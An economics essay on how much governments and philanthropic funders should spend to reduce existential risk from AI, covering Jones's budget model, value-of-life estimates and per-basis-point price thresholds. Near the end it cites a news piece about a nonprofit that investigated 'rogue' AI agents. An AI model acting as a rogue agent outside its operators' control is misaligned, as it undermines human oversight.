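Reducing existential risk requires a country to give up some consumption, so its government has to decide how much the extra safety is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity in response. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Jones models only extinction, and his main results count only what people alive today would pay for their own survival.

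### A condition for the best budget

In Jones's model, a society with income *y* spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest. After a period of several years it faces a one-time risk of extinction, δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If it survives, its people enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value of *V*. The best budget maximises:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + [1 − δ(*x*)] × β*V*

Here *u* is the welfare people get from consumption, and β (beta) discounts later welfare. Other existential risks affect the model only by lowering β, because they make people less likely to enjoy later years.

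At the best budget, the last dollar spent on safety costs as much welfare today as it saves in the future. Jones rearranges this condition as:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption, where *s* is the share of income spent on safety. The elasticity is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so the multiple is around 180.

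For a rough lower estimate, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

If the elasticity is the same at every level of spending, the first few dollars must be extremely effective, and the best budget can never be zero. This is true even of a seemingly cautious elasticity of 0.01, at which doubling the budget would remove only 0.7% of the risk. In Jones's full model, the elasticity instead shrinks towards zero as spending does.

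### The calibrated results

On that curve, risk falls exponentially towards a floor:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−α*x*</sup>

The starting risk is δ<sub>0</sub>, the share of it that spending can remove is φ (phi), and α (alpha) measures how effective spending is. In the baseline case the starting risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

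| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
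| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

An approximation in the paper shows where spending stops being worthwhile:

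*s* ≈ willingness to pay − 1 / (ξ*T*)

Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. By the time the danger arrives, a typical 40-year-old will have about 30 years left to live instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life to about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP. The second term adjusts for effectiveness. It depends on ξ (xi), the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and *T*, the number of years until the danger arrives. With ξ at one half and *T* at ten, the term is 20%.

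At a 1% risk, the approximation gives a budget of 40% of GDP, which is much too high because the approximation works only for small budgets. At a 0.5% risk it gives 10%, close to the full model's 8.3%. The approximate budget falls to zero at a starting risk of about 0.33%, where willingness to pay is 20% of a year's GDP. In the full model, the budget reaches zero at a risk of about 0.24%, below which even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction.

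### One project that halves the risk

Suppose society has one possible project instead of a smooth curve, and the project either halves a 1% risk or does nothing. Jones does not consider this case, but by his valuation success is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. Society has to compare that with the project's total cost.

A ten-year project that needs 3% of GDP a year costs 30% of a year's GDP in total and is worth funding, while one that needs 8% a year costs 80% and is not. Society should pay at most a little under 6% a year, since each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before. Half the required funding would achieve nothing, so a government that can raise only 1.5% a year for the 3% project should spend nothing on it. If that project might not work even when fully funded, it is worth paying for only if its chance of success is above about one half.

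These limits depend on treating GDP and consumption as equal, as Jones does. But GDP per person is about $85,000, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 118 years of GDP per person, not 180. Halving the risk is then worth about 40% of a year's GDP. The 3% project still passes, but a 5% project no longer does.

Jones's smooth curve can also describe a single project whose total required spending is unknown. If each additional dollar has the same chance of completing the project while it remains unfinished, expected risk falls exactly as in his formula. But the best policy is different if the government can see whether the project has succeeded. Failure so far doesn't lower the next dollar's chance of success, so a project that was worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds or the danger arrives, as long as the cost of giving up consumption doesn't rise much.

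### Ten years of cost

The total-cost test also shows a problem in the calibrated results. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. In the baseline case, it removes two thirds of the removable risk, a reduction worth only about 0.4 years' GDP. The best budget should be at least as good as spending nothing, but this one costs nearly four times as much as the risk reduction is worth.

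The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how much risk it removes, but only one year of spending when he weighs the cost against the value of life, which he measures in years of consumption. The 1.8% estimate has the same ambiguity, because it is a share of one year's consumption. Spread over ten years, it would be 0.18% a year.

In Jones's equation, counting all ten years of cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget at a 1% risk then falls to zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. The published budgets of 8.3% and 15.8% then apply to risks of 5% and 10%, which are also the medians in the survey of AI researchers. At a 1% risk, counting one future generation as Jones does would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year. In the simulations, where the risk never exceeds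 2%, about five runs in six would give a budget of zero.

The units also agree if safety spending is ten times as effective as Jones assumes, so that a tenth of a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. At a 1% risk, the best budget is then about 2% of GDP a year for ten years. A high value of life therefore isn't enough to justify a large budget without a high risk, effective spending or concern for future people.

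Jones ends his August 2025 slides with a more modest figure, saying it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Spending this much for ten years would be worth the cost if it lowered extinction risk by a little under 3 basis points. On his baseline curve, it would lower the risk by only about 1.1 basis points, so this budget is also justified only if spending is more effective than he assumes.

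### Does a life stay worth $10 million?

The $10 million value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks, typically a 1-in-10,000 change in the yearly risk of dying, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At the same rate, each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, which is more than many people could raise.

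Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculates how the rate falls as the risk reduction grows. Suppose someone has wealth *w*, a chance *s* of surviving the year, and a value of *v* per statistical life for small risks. If that value falls in proportion to the wealth they have left, and money is worth nothing to them once they are dead, the most they would pay to raise their chance of survival by *d* is:

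*w* × [1 − (1 + *d*/*s*)<sup>−*sv*/*w*</sup>]

The table applies this to a person with $60,000, a 99% chance of survival and a starting value of $10 million.

| Cut in the risk of dying | Most the person would pay | Average per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million |

Hammitt finds even the $48,600 implausible. American households with incomes of around $60,000 spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing, so to pay that much they would have to give up nearly everything else. If the value of life falls faster as people become poorer, at a rate at the high end of existing estimates, the person would pay $31,100, or $3.1 million per expected life.

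At $5 million per life, halving a 1% risk is worth only 30% of a year's GDP, and the project that costs 3% a year for ten years roughly breaks even. But the value per life falls mainly because the payment takes up so much of the person's wealth. If the same person could draw on $600,000, about ten years' income, they would pay an average of $9.2 million per expected life saved for the full 1% reduction. A government that spreads the cost over a decade can therefore use a value fairly close to the usual one.

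Willingness to pay also depends on the starting level of risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, consider Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. Removing one bullet lowers the risk of death by one sixth whether the gun holds four bullets or one. A rational player should pay more when it holds four, because with three left they would still have a 50% chance of being dead anyway. This "dead-anyway effect" makes willingness to pay rise with baseline risk. A "high-payment effect" works against it, since people who spend more on safety become poorer and value their remaining money more.

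The dead-anyway effect is tiny when baseline risk is 1%. Hammitt calculates that if the chance of survival falls from 99% to 50%, the value of a statistical life rises from $10 million to at most $19.8 million. A government that faced a 50% risk and used the $10 million figure might underestimate what its citizens would pay to reduce it.

Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that public budgets should usually correct for this effect. A dying patient might spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure, but a public health budget comes from everyone, including people likely to live. If people with equal wealth had to agree on a policy before learning their own risks, they would choose the same risk reduction per dollar for everybody. This reason to correct for the effect doesn't apply to extinction, because all taxpayers face the same danger.

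Jones's model has no dead-anyway effect to correct. People pay for safety with consumption they would have enjoyed before the danger arrived, so a high risk of dying later doesn't make that consumption less valuable.

Concern for heirs can reverse the effect. In *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Breyer and Felder (2005) describe people whose families would lose their earnings if they died and who can't buy enough life insurance. Such people may value a dollar left to their families more than a dollar they have while alive, so a higher risk makes them less willing to spend on safety. The evidence is inconclusive, although in one survey the paper cites, people usually offered more when their baseline risk was lower. This reversal can't apply to extinction, which would leave no heirs, but concern for heirs may have influenced the choices behind the $10 million figure.

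In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. A sum of private values leaves out any loss beyond those deaths, such as the lives of future people. Lashkari also asks about catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as an extreme concentration of political power, which a value based on deaths can't measure. He thinks the comparison with Covid is thought-provoking but notes that the pandemic's deaths and the costs of responding to it were much clearer than those of AI. The surveys of AI risk may be biased, for example by how they frame their questions.

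### A cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley also use the value of a statistical life to assess their ten-year package of policies against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI over the next hundred years, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they total about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Since a global catastrophe, as Shulman and Thornley define it, would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, around ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

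Most of the package's cost goes to biosecurity. The Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, and Shulman and Thornley assume the same amount for the following five. A network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater would cost about $122 billion over the decade. Shulman and Thornley also allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk and another $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

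About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost even if only those Americans count and the total benefit is the most cautious estimate, $646 billion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. With the preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the total benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

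The pandemic policies may be justified without an estimate of the risk of unprecedented disasters. One study estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the yearly risk is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The biosecurity part of the package costs about $30 billion a year.

Critics have objected that the case doesn't transfer well to other countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government uses a much lower value of life. One critic estimated that the same $400 billion package would bring Britain about 25 times less benefit, or roughly $26 billion. Shulman and Thornley reply that countries could share the cost. By their cautious figures, a $1 trillion project that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States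 alone but could be worthwhile for a coalition.

Critics also point out that officials distrust large spending decisions based on speculative estimates, and that a package can pass as a whole even if some of its parts would fail. Shulman and Thornley respond that each part would plausibly pass under less cautious assumptions, and that a speculative estimate may be too low as easily as too high. Whether the package passes depends on their estimate of how much it would lower the risk, which is a judgement. On the cautious assumptions, the package would break even by lowering the risk by about 6 basis points.

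Shulman and Thornley present cost-benefit analysis partly as a limit on what governments should do for future generations. If losing those generations were overwhelmingly bad, tiny reductions in existential risk could justify extreme sacrifices today, which voters would not accept. They would still have governments fund projects that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, up to the amount present citizens are willing to pay.

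Jones's biggest disagreement with Shulman and Thornley is over how much spending can reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion, about 1.3% of a year's American GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower AI risk by about 0.4 basis points, while Shulman and Thornley expect their package to lower risk by at least 10. The figures cover different dangers, but the more than twentyfold gap between them is still important.

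Both could still be roughly right about their own range of spending. Spending $400 billion on the best projects might reduce risk by 10 basis points, while spending a whole year's GDP might reduce it by only 25. Jones's curve can't represent this, because one number sets the effect of both the first dollar and the last trillion. A government that has spent little needs to know how steep the curve is at the start.

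### How much governments spend now

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that spending on AI safety should be far higher than it is, though he didn't say how much is spent now. One percent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley welcomed $20 million in AI safety research grants from the National Science Foundation in 2023, about one fifteen-thousandth of that sum. The grants were only one public programme, not total spending on AI safety.

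Biosecurity budgets are larger. The Biden administration's request averages about $17.6 billion a year, less than 0.06% of current GDP, though this is the amount requested, not the amount spent. For comparison, Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting and preventing climate change. He thinks the dangers of climate change are more concrete and its trends easier to predict.

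Public budgets also omit some of what society gives up to reduce risk. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect how companies develop AI. If a rule delays a useful system for a year, people lose whatever they would have gained from it in that time, but this loss doesn't appear in any safety budget. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research, which would combine public spending with this kind of loss.

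A government can increase a small budget before deciding what the final one should be. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, an extra $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.15 basis points.

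## Setting a funder's maximum price for risk reduction

A foundation has a fixed sum to give away, whereas a government can raise its safety budget if the benefits justify it. The most a foundation should pay for a basis point of risk reduction therefore depends on what else its money could buy. Published prices range from about $5 million to $20 billion per basis point, largely because they were calculated to answer different questions.

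### Three questions about price

NunoSempere distinguishes three questions. The first is what averting a catastrophe is worth. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, lowering its risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. He suggests valuing a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000. If each person has 40 years left, the reduction is worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion, even without counting future generations.

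The second question is at what price risk reduction would save lives as cheaply as the best global health charities. A donor choosing between malaria nets and pandemic prevention needs to know this. If those charities can save a life for about $5,000, the price is $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction, again counting only people alive today.

The third question is how cheaply the funder can reduce risk with the money available. Suppose a foundation with $100 million can fund work at $10 million per basis point or at $1 billion per basis point. Both prices are far below $4 billion, so both pass the first two tests. But the cheaper work would lower risk by 10 basis points, and the more expensive work by only 0.1. The foundation would have no reason to refuse the more expensive work if it applied only the first two tests.

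Ajeya Cotra described a rule for setting this price in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation gives away will do the least good. Spending a dollar today means giving up what that last dollar would have bought. The foundation should therefore fund everything that does more good per dollar than the last dollar would, and save the rest of its money. Its maximum price is what it expects to pay for its last basis point of risk reduction.

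Suppose the first basis point of risk reduction costs $100,000 and each further one costs $100,000 more than the one before. A foundation with $10 billion can buy about 447 basis points, the last of which costs about $45 million. It should fund divisible projects only if they cost less than this per basis point, but a single cut-off can fail when projects must be funded whole.

### A floor, a benchmark and a ceiling

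Few funders know their own curve well enough to calculate a last-dollar price. NunoSempere tried to set limits without knowing the curve. SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned the work some years ago, and he published it in July 2026.

For his lower threshold, he imagines that funders spend all their money and eliminate existential risk. He estimates that they have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk is 7% to 30%. Dividing the money by the risk gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point. He thinks funders should be eager to support anything cheaper than that.

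His benchmark is technical AI safety research, which he considers reasonably easy to expand. He guesses that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. It has 300 to 10,000 members, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked for three to seven years on average. These figures imply a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

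The centre of that range depends on how the prices are averaged. The median is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, because the price becomes enormous in simulated cases where the community achieved almost nothing. A funder with a fixed sum should average the basis points per dollar instead. If a project's price is equally likely to be $1 million or $1 billion per basis point, the mean price is about $500 million. But $1 million buys either one basis point or a thousandth of one, an average of about half a basis point, so the effective price is about $2 million per basis point. Averaged this way, NunoSempere's estimate for AI safety research is about $7.4 million per basis point.

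SoGive doubted some of NunoSempere's inputs. It suspected that the community was smaller than he assumed, that its members had shorter careers, and that it had reduced risk by more, all of which would lower the price. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it. The estimate is also an average for past work, and the next researcher might achieve less. NunoSempere replied that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, selects people who are probably at least as effective as the average.

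The upper threshold comes from a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lowers risk from 100% to zero. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives a total cost of about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion per basis point. His model also gives a median of $3.2 billion per basis point, with a mean of $6.6 billion. He would reject anything more expensive, because an approach at that price could not solve the whole problem even if all of humanity worked on it.

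This ceiling would rise to about $10.5 billion per basis point if the same project removed a 30% risk instead of a 100% risk. NunoSempere also acknowledges that a limit on what humanity could spend does not strictly limit what a small group of donors should pay. Still, a foundation with $10 billion could buy only about three basis points at $3.2 billion each, so it should be able to find something better.

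### Why the floor is a poor cut-off

The lower threshold is the whole budget divided by the whole risk, which is the average price per basis point at which the budget would eliminate the risk. A foundation that used it as a cut-off could leave most of its money unspent. In the example where each basis point costs $100,000 more than the one before, suppose the total risk is 20%, or 2,000 basis points, so that the foundation's $10 billion budget gives a threshold of $5 million. If the foundation refused to pay more than that for any basis point, it would buy 50 for about $125 million. With a cut-off of $45 million, it would buy 447 basis points.

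The figure of $5 million per basis point is a minimum for the correct maximum price, provided that all the money goes to reducing existential risk. If the budget runs out before the risk is eliminated, the foundation pays more than $5 million per basis point on average, and with diminishing returns the last basis point costs more than that average. This minimum doesn't apply if the money could eliminate the risk with some left over, as NunoSempere points out.

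The threshold also falls when the foundation raises its estimate of the risk. If the estimate goes from 20% to 40%, the threshold drops from $5 million to $2.5 million. Halving it makes sense if each project removes a fixed share of the risk. Each project then removes twice as many basis points as before, so the last-dollar price falls from $45 million to about $22 million and the foundation funds the same projects. But if each project removes a fixed number of percentage points, neither the projects nor the budget has changed, and the maximum price should stay at $45 million. Lowering it would lead the foundation to reject projects that are still worth funding.

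### What the older figures measure

In 2021, Linch Zhang answered the third question by suggesting a price between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction, based on a rough sense of the grants then available. Zhang was comfortable with $100 million if the estimate was robust, and leaned towards paying $300 million for urgent projects. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding the project itself but would have paid for more research or a small start. Zhang later described the figures as off-the-cuff.

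NunoSempere reads Cotra's $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, as a threshold for comparison with global health, but in the interview Cotra presents it as the estimated cost-effectiveness of one very large biosecurity programme. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could usefully spend all its money on the long-term future if it had to, so it looked for something like GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people and could absorb billions of dollars without becoming much less effective.

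The programme would pay for research, vaccine stockpiles and faster detection, so that the world could respond to a new pathogen within weeks. Open Philanthropy assumed that humanity would develop this ability eventually and that the money would bring it forward by several months or a year. The benefit is the risk averted during that time. On Ord's estimate of 3% per century, engineered pandemics pose about 3 basis points of risk a year. If the new ability removed a tenth of that risk, having it a year earlier would avert 0.3 basis points. At $20 billion per basis point, that would justify a $6 billion programme.

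Cotra called the estimate conservative and thought AI safety was more cost-effective. If the estimate is right, a funder that can run such a programme never needs to pay more than $20 billion per basis point, but should expect to find much cheaper work. The programme would fail NunoSempere's upper test at either the median or the mean.

| Price | Cost per basis point | Basis points for $10 billion |
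|---|---|---|
| Average price of complete success | $5.4 million | 1,850 |
| Technical AI safety research, median | $27 million | 375 |
| Zhang's range | $100 million to $1 billion | 10 to 100 |
| "Mega Manhattan project", median | $3.2 billion | 3 |
| Match for global health at $5,000 per life | $4 billion | 2.5 |
| Cotra's biosecurity programme | $20 billion | 0.5 |

NunoSempere also cites a Rethink Priorities model in which $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which appears to be a mistake. If the 0.6% means percentage points, it equals 60 basis points, and the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If it means a share of the existing risk, the price is higher. The corrected figure falls within or above Zhang's range, not below NunoSempere's floor.

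### The money available in 2026

Funding has grown since NunoSempere made his estimates, which started from about $10 billion at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the assets of its main funder, Good Ventures, had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. Applying that increase to his starting figure gives about $15 billion for all causes.

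Spending has risen faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

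The AI company Anthropic could add much more. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 stock market flotation (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). At the same price, the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were worth about $136 billion. This money is for all causes, and its owners have not decided where most of it will go. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and they may have to wait up to a year before selling shares.

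The table shows NunoSempere's lower threshold recalculated under three assumptions. The first includes half of Good Ventures' $15 billion. The other two add a tenth and a third, respectively, of the $248 billion connected with Anthropic.

| Money for existential risk | Price if the risk is 30% | 15% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.5 billion | $2.5 million | $5 million | $11 million |
| $32 billion | $11 million | $21 million | $46 million |
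| $90 billion | $30 million | $60 million | $129 million |

The shares going to existential risk are guesses, and they affect the result as much as the estimate of the risk does. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models the same problem. He or she starts with an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets and narrows it by how much donors can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. That estimate covers the OpenAI Foundation as well as Anthropic's founders and employees, so adding it to the Anthropic figures would double-count some money. Giving away 10% of it a year would provide about $37 billion. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that a sum of roughly this size would be less than a tenth of all American giving.

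The total also changes quickly. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at about 30% less than it was worth at the flotation price less than four weeks later. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of them. A funder that bases its maximum price on the value of these companies' shares should expect to revise it often.

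### How new money changes the price

A larger budget should raise the maximum price, because funders use up the cheapest projects. How far it rises depends on the response curve. Quadrupling the example's $10 billion budget to $40 billion roughly doubles the last-dollar price, from $45 million to $89 million. Under logarithmic returns the price would quadruple, and with the exponent that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's opportunities it would rise by about 70%. NunoSempere's lower threshold always rises in proportion to the budget, as if returns were logarithmic.

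Coefficient Giving has already made this kind of change in global health, halving the benefit it requires per dollar (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, up from the $50 implied by its previous standard. It made the change mainly because it expected more money from Good Ventures and other donors in later years. Under the old standard, it would have refused projects in 2026 that were better than those it expected to fund later.

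A funder can allow for the chance that the new money never arrives. Suppose the last-dollar price is equally likely to rise from $45 million to $89 million or to stay the same. A saved $1 million would then buy 0.011 or 0.022 basis points, an average of 0.017. Ignoring interest, the funder should therefore pay up to about $60 million per basis point today. It might pay somewhat more for work that helps organisations grow, since Coefficient Giving argues that they need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well.

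Funders that support the same field should aim for the same maximum price. If one pays up to $100 million per basis point while another stops at $20 million, moving money from the first funder's most expensive projects to those the second narrowly rejects would buy about five times as much risk reduction. Copying another funder's standard is not always a good way to set a shared price. NunoSempere decided against using the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark, partly because the fund's returns fall quickly as it spends more and it devotes only about an hour to each grant. If two funders agree on the best project but disagree about the second best, each may also wait for the other to pay for the best one.

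A small donor has to respond to what the large funders do. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder in the field. If Coefficient Giving starts funding everything below $40 million per basis point, a donor who used to find projects at $10 million must pay more or look for good work that the large funder has missed or cannot fund.

Staff time can also limit how much a funder achieves. Coefficient Giving names it as the main obstacle to expanding its impact, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A funder short of staff time also has to consider how much risk reduction it achieves per hour of that time. Suppose a $1 million grant at $10 million per basis point takes 40 hours to assess, and a $20 million grant at $40 million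 per basis point takes 80. The larger grant costs four times as much per basis point but achieves two and a half times as much risk reduction per hour. If the funder can't spend its whole budget, it should assess the larger grant first.

### Projects that may do harm

Some projects could increase existential risk. NunoSempere worries that AI safety work may have drawn attention to how powerful AI could become, and so encouraged less careful people to build it. He notes that members of the rationality community, an online movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A funder could support only work that seems unlikely to do harm, or could accept the risk and subtract the expected harm from the expected benefit. NunoSempere also suggests that the danger may be smaller now that AI already gets so much attention.

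Suppose a $20 million project has a 50% chance of lowering risk by 3 basis points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. An evaluator who ignored the possible harm would expect a reduction of 1.5 basis points, at about $13 million per basis point. With the harm included, the expected reduction is 0.3 basis points, at about $67 million per basis point. If the chance of harm were also 50%, the expected reduction would be zero, and the project would not be worth funding at any price.

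If a project is harmful on balance, its price per basis point is meaningless. A $10 million project that raises risk by one basis point has a calculated price of minus $10 million, so sorting projects from cheapest to most expensive would put it first. The evaluator should therefore remove such projects before calculating prices.

### Assessing a grant

The earlier example of a $30 million pandemic warning project, with an expected benefit of 0.6 basis points, shows the order in which an evaluator might make these checks.

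1. **Check that the project does something, and estimate its net effect.** If there is a 5% chance that the project raises risk by one basis point, for example by showing attackers how to avoid detection, the net benefit is 0.55 basis points.
2. **Subtract what would happen without the grant.** The one-in-three chance that governments would have adopted the system anyway cuts the benefit to 0.4 basis points, or 0.35 after subtracting the possible harm. The price is then about $86 million per basis point.
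3. **Check who else has to pay.** If the project also needs $30 million from another foundation, the two together pay $171 million per basis point. Each could approve its half at $86 million although neither would accept the full price.
4. **Apply the outer limits.** At $86 million, the project is well below the $3.2 billion ceiling and well above the $5.4 million floor, so neither settles the matter. If the price had been below the floor, the evaluator should have looked for a mistake before celebrating.
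5. **Compare it with the last dollar and the best alternative.** A foundation with a last-dollar price of $45 million should refuse. If new donors had already raised that price to $89 million, it should narrowly accept, unless the staff time could achieve more elsewhere.

When the answer depends on money that may not arrive, the evaluator can look for a smaller first stage. A $2 million trial with one government might show whether others would adopt the system, and the foundation could decide on the remaining $28 million once it knows how much of the pledged money has arrived.
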